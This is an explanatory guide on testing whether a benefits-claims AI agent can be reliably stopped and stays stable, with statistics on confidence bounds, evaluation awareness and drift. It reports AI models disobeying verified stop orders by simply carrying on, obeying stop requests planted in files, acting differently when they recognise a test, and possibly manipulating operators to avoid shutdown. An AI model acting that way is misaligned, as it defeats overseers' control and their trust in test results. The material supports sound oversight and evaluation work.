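In a compliance test, the inspector orders the agent to stop and records whether it obeys. If the agent can't tell who sent the order, the result is hard to interpret. A claimant could write "Head office has suspended all payments" in a supporting letter, and an agent that obeyed would leave everyone else unpaid.

Biyani and colleagues dealt with this by giving each model a tool that checked a digital signature on the request. They ran 63,000 tests with the tool and a smaller set without it. Separately, they hid 32 stop requests per model in files and query results that the model read while working. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of computer tasks.

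| Model | Did not obey, with signature check | Did not obey, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

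Fable 5 almost never stopped for a hidden request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of them. A test that used only genuine orders would make Fable 5 look disobedient and Gemini look safe, because it would give a high score to a model that obeys anybody. The last column is a rough guide, since each model received only 32 hidden requests, 20 of them in code files.

Orders to stop the claims agent should therefore arrive through a channel that claimants can't write to, with a signature the agent can check. Its standing instructions should give these orders priority over any claim, even one that is nearly finished. The inspector then tests whether the agent obeys genuine orders and ignores false ones planted in claim documents.

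A model may disobey a signed request even after verifying it. In tests based on real conversations with software developers, 61% of the replies in which the model disobeyed came after it had verified the request, so doubt about the sender can't explain them.

### Adding a control condition

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming to earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. It recommends that researchers use proper control conditions, rely less on anecdotes, and describe models in terms of thoughts and desires only when there is good reason to.

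The basic control for a compliance test is a set of identical runs without a stop order. Suppose the claims agent takes no further action in 96 of 100 runs after a stop order, but also takes none in 90 of 100 runs without one, because it had usually just finished its last claim. The first result is then weak evidence that the agent obeys stop orders, and the inspector should repeat the test with plenty of claims waiting.

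Control runs, which omit the order, can also show that apparent resistance is probably part of an agent's routine. For example, the agent might change its own settings in four of 100 runs after an order and make the same changes in four of 100 runs without one. The office should still remove the agent's permission to make these changes.

A third set of runs can use an irrelevant message, such as "The canteen closes at three today." If the agent also drops its current claim after that message, any interruption may have the same effect, and the test hasn't shown that the agent responds to the order itself.

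### Varying the words and the moment

Biyani and colleagues worded their requests in six ways, including a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer and a warning that the model had used 95% of its budget. The wording that models disobeyed most often varied between sets of tasks. In the developer conversations, Qwen disobeyed 18.2% of plain orders, compared with an average of 6.1% across all six wordings. Kimi responded to one budget warning by trying to finish faster.

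With the signature check in place, models disobeyed least often in all three sets of tasks when the message told them somebody had cancelled the task. That message didn't contain the word "stop". The result fits the task-focus explanation, because cancelling a task removes the reason to finish it, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

Whether a system obeys can also depend on when it is told to stop. On one set of programming tasks, DeepSeek's rate of disobedience rose from 1.6% near the start of the recorded work to 6.1% near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

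The inspector should test the claims agent with stop messages that staff would use, such as "Stop now", "The head of service has ordered an emergency halt" and "Finance has cancelled today's payment run". The inspector should try each message at the start, middle and end of a claim, and report the results for each wording separately, since an average could hide one that often fails. The test should also resemble ordinary work, so that the model is less likely to recognise it as a test.

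### Reporting obedience and the mechanism separately

A model that replies "terminate" hasn't necessarily stopped anything. Biyani and colleagues recorded such replies but did not establish that a process had shut down permanently. A model can also disobey without refusing. In the runs without a signature check, 77% of disobedient responses contained no refusal or request for delay, and the model simply carried on. The inspector should therefore count residual actions rather than rely on the agent's reply.

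Compliance tests also miss an agent's attempts to keep its operator from giving an order. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. To reduce that risk, the office can give supervisors figures directly from the payment ledger, and the inspector can compare the agent's summaries with those figures.

A report on the claims agent might contain these results:

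| What the inspector tests | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to genuine orders | Send 100 signed orders with the forced stop disconnected. | The agent obeys 97 and keeps paying claims after three. |
| Resistance to false orders | Plant 50 unsigned orders in claim documents. | The agent ignores 48 and stops for two. |
| The forced stop | Replace the model with a script that ignores every order, and press stop 60 times. | The system halts within 60 seconds every time. |
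| Protection of the stop mechanism | Use the agent's passwords to try to change each of the mechanism's 40 settings. | The system rejects all 40 changes. |

Given these results, the office can rely on the forced stop and should use it without waiting to see whether the agent obeys. If the forced stop had failed, the 97 runs in which the agent obeyed would not make up for it, because the office most needs a forced stop when the agent does not obey, as in the other three runs.

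## How many trials a claim needs

The claims agent's forced stop worked 60 times out of 60. A stop that fails on average once in 20 attempts would still succeed 60 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so 60 successes can't show that the stop nearly always works. The inspector has to calculate from the observed count how high the true failure rate or flip rate could be.

### From a count to an interval

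Suppose the inspector tests 600 pairs, each from a different claim, and the decision differs on 18 of them. The measured flip rate is 3.0%, but another 600 claims would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates its two ends exactly:

- The upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer flips in 600 would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 4.7%.
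- The lower end is the rate at which 18 or more flips would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 1.8%.

The interval extends well above 2%, so the test doesn't support a claim of "below 2%". It doesn't refute the claim either, because an agent with a true flip rate of 1.9% could have produced 18 flips.

A quicker formula, based on the normal distribution, gives 1.6% to 4.4% here. After a test with no flips, it would give an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly treats it as certain that the agent never changes a decision. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI control policies in simulation, uses Clopper-Pearson because its guarantee holds for any number of trials. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that this method is conservative, so the intervals are often a little wider than necessary.

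For a claim of "below 2%", only the upper end of the interval matters, so the inspector can put the whole 5% chance of error there and use a one-sided limit. The plan's pass mark fits this method, since 12 flips in 1,000 give a one-sided limit of 1.9% and 13 give 2.1%. The two-sided interval for 12 flips reaches 2.1%, so the plan should specify which kind of limit it uses.

A good agent can fail by chance, especially in a small test. The agent in the table has a true flip rate of 1%, half the limit.

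| Pairs tested | Most flips that support "below 2%" | Chance that this agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 600 | 6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% |

An agent with a true flip rate of 2% has less than a 5% chance of passing any one of the larger tests, so they aren't more lenient.

### When nothing fails

If a stop fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

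(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. For the 60 stops in the plan, the exact bound is 4.9%.

The table compares such bounds with the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency stop, each level limits the probability of failure on demand. The table's times assume ten minutes per stop, day and night, as in the simulated payment system.

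| Failure rate below | Successes needed, with no failures | Testing time | Level with this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours | SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 21 days | SIL 3 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 208 days | SIL 4 |

At 99% confidence, each row needs about half as many trials again.

The office can't call its stop button SIL 2 after 299 successes. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) points out that the standard's numbers apply to whole safety functions, including their hardware. The standard sets no such numbers for software, whose failures it attributes to design faults rather than chance.

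In classical statistics, 95% confidence means that a system which misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It is easy to misread as the chance that the claim is true, which is how Ladkin describes it when he puts that chance at better than 19 in 20. Suppose 100 offices each test a stop button 299 times, and that 90 of the buttons fail 1% of the time while ten never fail. On average, 4.5 of the 90 will pass by luck, along with all ten of the others, so about 31% of the buttons that pass will miss the target.

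### Where testing runs out

Aircraft makers often have to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They show that testing alone can't establish such a rate. If an assessor knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

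*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reaches the same conclusion from classical statistics. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

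Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and are quick to test. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. The stop button is more like this system than like an aircraft. If the office uses it once a month and it fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of a failed stop in a year is about 1.2%. Three weeks of testing could support the 0.1% failure rate.

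Fast computers make it practical to test some claims that need very many trials. Suppose a national payment system checks 50 million instructions a year and may wrongly release only one. Supporting that rate takes about 150 million tests without a wrong release, which a computer could finish in under two days at a millisecond each. But someone would have to show that the 150 million invented instructions resemble real ones and that the test program would detect a wrong release. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes this point about cheaper testing in general. It also corrects readers who credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed numerical limit. How much testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

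### Thirty scenarios are not 600 trials

The formulas assume independent trials, in which one result gives no information about another. Suppose the inspector writes 30 stop scenarios, such as a long queue or a slow network, and runs each one 20 times without a failure. If these were 600 independent trials, the upper bound would be 0.5%. But a stop that works once in a scenario will probably work again in it, so repeats add less information than new scenarios.

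Let *m* be the number of runs per scenario and ρ the correlation between runs of the same scenario. When ρ is 0, repeats are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and when it is 1, every repeat gives the same result. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Running 30 scenarios 20 times each gives 600 trials, but runs of the same scenario may be correlated. If none of the trials fails and they are all independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5%. With an assumed correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of trials is 600 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 90, and the bound rises to about 3.3%. With a ρ of 1, repeat runs add no information, so the effective number is 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

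If no run fails, the results don't vary, so the inspector can't estimate ρ from them and has to assume a value. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured a similar correlation by running agents up to 64 times on each question. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, so 0.3 looks optimistic. At 0.774, the 600 runs count as about 38 independent runs, and the bound is 7.5%. These correlations measure whether answers were correct, so they are only a rough guide to the correlation for stops.

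If the number of runs is fixed, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend testing more cases and repeating each one fewer times. The table shows the effect for 600 runs without a failure and a ρ of 0.3.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective number of trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 60 | 10 | 162 | 1.8% |
| 150 | 4 | 316 | 0.9% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |

Their own formula for the margin of error goes against this advice by treating all runs as independent. For 30 scenarios run 20 times each, it would make the margin 2.6 times too small.

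The same correction applies to flips. Ten rewordings of each of 60 claims give 600 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. If 18 of the 600 pairs changed the decision and ρ were 0.3, the effective number of pairs would be 162, and the interval would be much wider than the 1.8% to 4.7% calculated by treating them as independent.

Resetting the system before each trial removes one source of dependence between trials. *CORE-RL* does this and draws a new random starting state each time. But a reset can hide faults that take time to appear. Ladkin notes that an operating system is very unlikely to fail in the first moments after it starts. If the claims agent's stop gets slower over a week of continuous work, tests on freshly started copies won't show it. The inspector could let each copy work for a random length of time before pressing stop, though this takes longer.

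Dependence between tests can make extra tests worthless. In the extreme case that Salako and Zhao describe, every test has the same outcome, so a system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 99.99% chance of passing however many tests there are. They also calculated how confident a sceptical assessor should be as successes accumulate. The assessor gave a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated, and the calculation assumed the most damaging form of correlation. Confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero, because after enough successes a test that can't reveal failures becomes a more likely explanation than a reliable system.

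That is a worst case, and an inspector shouldn't cut a test short because of it. But checking the test may be more useful than adding another thousand runs. A colleague could secretly disconnect the stop button in 20 extra runs and see how many of these failures the test detects. If it detects only 16, then 299 clean stops support a bound of about 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

### How a figure becomes too flattering

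Adding trials after a failure makes a pass too easy. Suppose one of the 299 planned stops fails. The seller correctly says that 473 stops with one failure also support a rate below 1%, and offers to run 174 more. This second way to pass would raise the chance of passing from 5.0% to 7.6% for a system that fails exactly 1% of the time. The inspector could have allowed one failure by planning 473 stops from the start.

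Choosing the best result has a larger effect. Suppose an agent has a true flip rate of 2% in each of ten perturbation classes, and the pass mark is at most 12 flips in 1,000 pairs. The agent has just under a 4% chance of passing in any one class. If results for different classes are independent, it has about a 32% chance of passing in at least one, and a seller could advertise only that one. An inspector making a claim about the best class should divide the 5% chance of error by ten, which lowers the pass mark to nine flips. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also divides the permitted error among several bounds, in its case for agents that reuse a benchmark to judge changes to themselves.

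An average flip rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of claimants. Suppose 950 claimants wrote their own statements and 50 used a translator. The agent changes its decision on five of the 950 and seven of the 50. It passes overall, with 12 changes in 1,000, but the flip rate for translated statements is 14%, with an interval of about 6% to 27%. Even if none of the 50 decisions had changed, the upper bound would be 5.8%. A claim of "below 2%" for this group alone needs at least 149 pairs.

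Dropping failed runs can also hide the worst cases. Suppose the payment log is missing after nine of 299 stops, and the other 290 stops succeeded. Leaving out the nine gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate, while counting them as failures gives 5.2%. An overloaded server could lose the log and delay the stop, so the nine missing results may well include failures. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and other failed runs as wrong answers.

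Some published results can't support any bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the formula. The paper chose one result per developer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even less informative, because it could mean no failures in ten trials or one failure in 250, rounded down.

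### Adding engineering evidence

The claims agent's office may know more about the stop mechanism than the tests show. Suppose the mechanism is a small circuit, independent of the model, that cuts the agent's connection to the payment system. An engineer can examine every part of it, which nobody can do with a language model.

Such an examination doesn't measure how often the circuit fails. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, treat this kind of evidence as grounds for confidence that software has no serious faults at all. The inspector can combine that confidence with the test results. Let θ be the probability, before testing, that the circuit has no faults, and *q* its failure rate if it does have one. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next stop fails is

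(1 − θ)*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

Nobody knows *q*, so the inspector uses the value that makes a failure at the next stop most likely. A large *q* would probably have caused a failure in the tests, and a tiny one would rarely cause one later. With θ = 90% and 299 clean stops, the worst value is about 0.35%, and the chance that the next stop fails is at most 1 in 7,600. With θ = 50%, it is at most 1 in 1,100. These are average probabilities that depend on θ, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95% bounds.

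Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a similar method for aircraft software. They warn that systems with AI components may not qualify for it, because it depends on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They would put simpler, well-understood guards around the AI. In the benefits office, the calculation can therefore cover the stop circuit but not whether the model obeys a command to stop.

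The result is only as good as θ, which could come from the maker's record. If a maker has built *k* similar circuits and none had faults, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) that the next has none, so eight successes support 90%. The new circuit must be truly similar, and the earlier eight must be known to have had no faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers had collected little hard evidence of whether good practice works. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably remain part of such claims. The inspector should therefore state θ and who chose it, so that a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation.

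A second, independent way to stop a system can help more than further tests of the first. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had a software-based protection system with a target of one failure in 1,000 demands and a hardwired one with a target of one in 10,000. The product of the two targets is one in 10 million, the figure Littlewood and Strigini cite for the station's protection system as a whole.

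That multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose the office has a software stop and a separate network cut-off, and each fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together 0.01% of the time. But if both need the same login server, and it is down 0.5% of the time, they fail together at least 50 times as often. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI agents for the same reason, since agents that use the same model tend to fail together. The inspector should look for shared power, networks, passwords and staff, then disable each shared part and try both stops.

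### A results statement for the claims agent

According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), the main risk of statistical certificates is that people read them as unconditional safety claims, and the paper puts its assumptions next to its results. The model statement below also puts them together. Its two limits each have 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are right could be as low as 90%.

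| | Stability | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On first claims from people in part-time work, rewording the claimant's statement without changing its facts changes fewer than 2% of decisions. | When a supervisor presses stop during normal work, the agent halts within 60 seconds. |
| System | The agent tested in October 2026, with the model version, prompt, tools, settings and memory listed in the plan. | The same agent, with its stop button, payment queue and simulated payment system. |
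| Counts | 8 changed decisions in 1,000 pairs, each from a different claim. Two runs of the original wording differed on 5 claims. | 60 halts within 60 seconds in 60 attempts. |
| Rate and one-sided 95% upper limit | 0.8%, with a limit of 1.4%. | No failures, with a limit of 4.9%. |
| Conclusion | The test supports the claim. | The test supports "fewer than 5% of stops fail". It does not support "fewer than 1%", which would need 299 successes. |
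| Incomplete runs | In one pair, only one version received a decision. The 8 changes include it. | None. |
| Assumptions | The claims are a random sample of recent ones. Restoring the memory kept each run from affecting the next. The caseworker caught every rewording that altered a fact. | The 60 stops are independent and cover typical working conditions. The payment ledger recorded every payment. |
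| Engineering evidence | None. | An engineer reviewed the independent stop circuit. The 4.9% limit gives no credit for this. |
| Exclusions | Correctness of decisions, other types of claim, wording that somebody has searched for deliberately, and later changes to the system. | Unusual conditions such as a lost network, which have separate results; whether staff have the authority to press stop; and later changes to the system. |

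## Why a pass may not hold in use, and when to test again

The October results show how a test copy of the claims agent behaved over a few days. The benefits office wants to rely on them in January, when the live agent is paying people. The results may not hold then if the agent recognised the test, if the seller tuned it to pass, or if the agent or its surroundings have changed since October.

### When the agent recognises a test

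*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. The claims agent might recognise a test from a simulated payment system that releases money every ten minutes, or from invented bank statements that don't match the payslips. If it then decides more carefully than usual, its flip rate in the test will be lower than in real use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the models' written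 reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, so models sometimes mistake real work for a test.

Such figures depend heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of its 15 models. The figures also depend on the model. OpenAI warns that each generation recognises tests more easily, from clues such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a model may recognise a test environment that its predecessor did not.

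An agent can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without changing its decisions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

| Question | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model say that it is in a test? | Count the remarks in its written reasoning. | It may recognise a test and not mention it. |
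| Does it distinguish tests from real use internally? | Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. | This requires access to the model's internals, and the probe may only detect the layout of test questions. |
| Does it behave differently in a test? | Compare its behaviour on matched cases, of which one looks more like a test. | It may treat both as tests. |

The first two measures can disagree. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) studied six open models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the best probe for each model picked out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at most 6.1% of any model's replies contained even a weak hint that the model had noticed a test, and the probe's scores barely predicted which replies did. An inspector who only counts such remarks could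 miss most cases in which a model recognises a test.

Behaviour is the most important measure for an inspector. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, calculate the gap between two matched contexts, *c*₁ and *c*₂, as

|*S*(*c*₁) − *S*(*c*₂)|,

where *S* is a rate such as the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Across 35 models, this share averaged 18.0% for the original requests and 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. However, it fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. The models may have become more cautious because of the extra emphasis, and not because of the grader. Nayan and colleagues also compared their various measures of evaluation awareness with each other. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, a strong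 link between how well a model recognised tests and how far it resisted changes of framing like these. They conclude that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to how safely a model will behave in use.

Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had little or no effect on open models' answers.

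Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their results depended on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, an inspector can't assume that the true flip rate is higher than the measured one.

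In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Half of the runs began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result covers one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a minor model update can make a previously reliable test misleading.

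Developers don't always publish the information an inspector would need to correct for this. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that recognising a test seemed to influence a choice the model made. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

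The inspector of the claims agent can run 500 claims with and without a line saying that they are part of a test, then compare the decisions and the flip rates. Each version needs two runs, so that chance differences aren't mistaken for an effect of the line. A large gap is a warning that the test results may not hold in use, but a small gap is less informative, because the agent may have recognised a test both times. The inspector should also compare the test results with the live agent's records. If the agent refers 12% of claims to a caseworker in the test but only 7% of similar claims in service, the test doesn't represent normal use.

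The main way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to make the test more realistic, with copies of real claims, documents that agree with each other and the payment system's usual timetable. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also try to suppress its recognition of a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which this made a specially trained model behave during a test as it did with real users. The paper still calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

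Sometimes an inspector should draw no conclusion from a test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on the tests too often. Tests of the forced stop are less vulnerable to this problem, since the inspector can run them with a script in place of the model.

### When the seller tunes the agent to the test

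In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The discrepancy came to light after researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that some malicious software similarly stays inactive until it has left the analyst's test environment.

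A seller can produce a misleading result without such deception. If the seller of the claims agent knows that the inspector will change date formats and reword statements, it may train the agent on exactly those changes. The agent does get better at handling them, but the result then gives little evidence of how it handles unannounced changes.

One sign of tuning is that the agent's decisions are more stable on old test items than on new ones. If the agent changes its decision on five of 1,000 pairs from last year's test but on 30 of 1,000 new pairs that the inspector made in the same way, it has probably learned the old pairs. Any claim that passes through the seller's servers is no longer secret, so the inspector should use most items once and keep some old ones only for this comparison.

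Unannounced tests make it harder for the seller to prepare a special version for the test. Suppose the seller saves money by running a cheaper model on 30% of days. A test on one random day has a 70% chance of missing it, but eight tests on independently chosen days have about a 6% chance of all missing it (0.7⁸). Surprise tests work only if the contract allows them and the test claims arrive through the same accounts as ordinary claims. Otherwise, the seller can switch models as soon as the inspector logs in.

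Sampling claims from live traffic is the closest an inspector can get to testing the agent in real use. The inspector takes claims that the live agent has already decided, so the seller could influence the results only by changing how the agent treats real claimants. The inspector then gives the same claims and their rewordings to a copy of the agent with that day's memory. If the copy often disagrees with the live decisions on the original wording, it may not match the live agent, and its flip rate is weak evidence of how stable the live agent is.

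### When the agent changes

A system with a new model version, system prompt, tool or permission is no longer the one that was tested. Comparing hashes can reveal most of these changes. Even a small change can mean that an earlier result no longer holds. For example, if the seller adds a tool that lets the agent schedule payments a week ahead, those payments may go out after a stop even though the ordinary queue is empty.

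Changes caused by accumulated memory are harder to handle because nobody announces them. Richard and colleagues divide the problem into three tasks: separating a real change in behaviour from noise, finding its cause, and correcting it.

For the first task, testers check whether the live system differs from its reference by more than the normal run-to-run variation. The reference has to stay fixed. If the office compared each night's decisions only with the previous night's, an agent that changed its decision on one more claim every week would never set off an alarm.

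Logs can show which memories the agent read before a decision, but not which of them affected it. Richard and colleagues suggest altering one memory and nothing else, and comparing the results with those of a copy without memory. Suppose the claims agent has a note about forged payslips from one employer and refers 30 of 40 claims from its employees. Without the note, it refers six. The note accounts for most of the referrals, but somebody who knows the facts still has to decide whether the extra caution is justified.

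If it isn't justified, deleting the note may not be enough. The agent may have copied the warning into a summary, and a sub-agent may have stored its own version. Old and corrected memories can also remain together, with nothing to show which is valid. The inspector can test whether a correction works by planting a false note in the test copy, letting the agent work for a day and then asking the office to remove the note. If the agent still treats that employer's workers differently than a copy that never had the note does, the correction has failed.

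Richard and colleagues also propose keeping a frozen twin, an exact copy of the system as certified, and giving it a sample of live cases from time to time. Differences between the twin's decisions and the live system's show how far accumulated memory has changed them. Keeping a twin of the claims agent depends on the model's supplier, who may withdraw the old version. Many of the methods the researchers review are untested in military operations, and they do not specify how large a change should trigger new tests.

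They would handle the remaining uncertainty by giving evidence an expiry condition and an owner. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically if any assumption fails. The October results could include the statement, "Valid until 31 January 2027, or until the model, prompt, tools or permissions change, whichever comes first. Owner: head of service." The date is a judgement. At 400 claims a day, the agent will have added about 25,000 claims to its experience in three months.

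### When the work or the people change

The agent's flip rate can rise even if the agent doesn't change. In the earlier example, the rate was about 1.5% because only 5% of claims were borderline. If a new savings limit raises that share to 10%, the rate rises to about 2.5% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.5%), which is above the 2% limit. The office can watch for this by counting borderline claims each week.

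The main risk of a heavier load is that the stop will fail. The October tests covered a backlog of up to 400 claims, so they give little evidence of whether it would work on a January morning with 900. Other agents can also interfere. The finance department might install one that resends failed payments, and after a stop it could resubmit every payment the office had just cancelled. Testing the finance agent alone wouldn't reveal this, because the fault appears only when both agents are running.

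The people may change too. In October, a supervisor could stop the agent and hand the work to caseworkers. By the following summer, the office may have moved most of them to other jobs. If a claim takes 20 minutes, handling 400 claims a day takes about 17 caseworkers. If only four are left, stopping the agent would add roughly 300 claims to the backlog every day, which gives the supervisor a strong reason to wait for more evidence before stopping it.

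One sign of this dependence is that staff rarely overrule the agent. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit, so they recommend recording when and why people reject its recommendations. The inspector can tell which has happened by including some obviously faulty recommendations in a training exercise. If supervisors approve them, approval has become a habit. The office can make the agent easier to stop by keeping enough trained caseworkers for urgent claims and agreeing in advance which events require a stop.

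### Automatic re-examination by a regulator

*Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, SFAIR, that lets a regulator keep testing a system after approving it. The regulator stores a copy of the approved system, and at random times SFAIR sends the same randomly chosen inputs to the copy and to the system in use and compares the results. It hides the file names, which might reveal what each input tests. A separate program on the provider's computer reports changes to the AI system's files or to the software it runs on. These measures are meant to stop a provider from predicting a test and swapping in a better-behaved system.

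The researchers tried SFAIR on one publicly available program that detects faces and classifies their gender. They tested accuracy, fairness, speed and robustness with 100 images each. In 500 rounds with an unchanged program, the average score was 79.83 out of 100 both before and after deployment. They then retrained the program with extra images. SFAIR flagged the new version, which averaged 90.06, compared with 79.72 for the approved copy.

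SFAIR was right to flag the retrained program even though its score had improved, because the earlier approval applied to a different system. The extra training images also came from the same public collection as the test images, which may explain some of the improvement. A regulator who looked only for falling scores would have missed both the change and the possibility that retraining had tuned the program to the test.

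Random selection protects the test items only for a while. Each round used 100 images from a pool of 500 per property, so a provider that recorded them would have seen about 89% of the pool after ten rounds (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The regulator therefore has to keep adding new images to the pool.

The design would need changes for the claims agent. SFAIR confirms a system's identity by checking that its outputs match exactly, so a language model whose outputs vary from run to run could fail that check even if it hadn't changed. SFAIR's accuracy test needs right answers, which come from labelled folders of images, and SFAIR doesn't test whether a system can be stopped. Elahi and colleagues accept that storing an approved copy may be impractical for systems as large as ChatGPT. They suggest comparing such systems with saved results instead, though a provider might then replay old answers.

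### A schedule for the claims agent

OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring of systems in use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for misbehaviour. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the audits can find faults that the other methods miss, but they don't show how common those faults are. A benefits office can use a similar mix on a smaller scale.

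| When | What the office or inspector does | What requires action |
|---|---|---|
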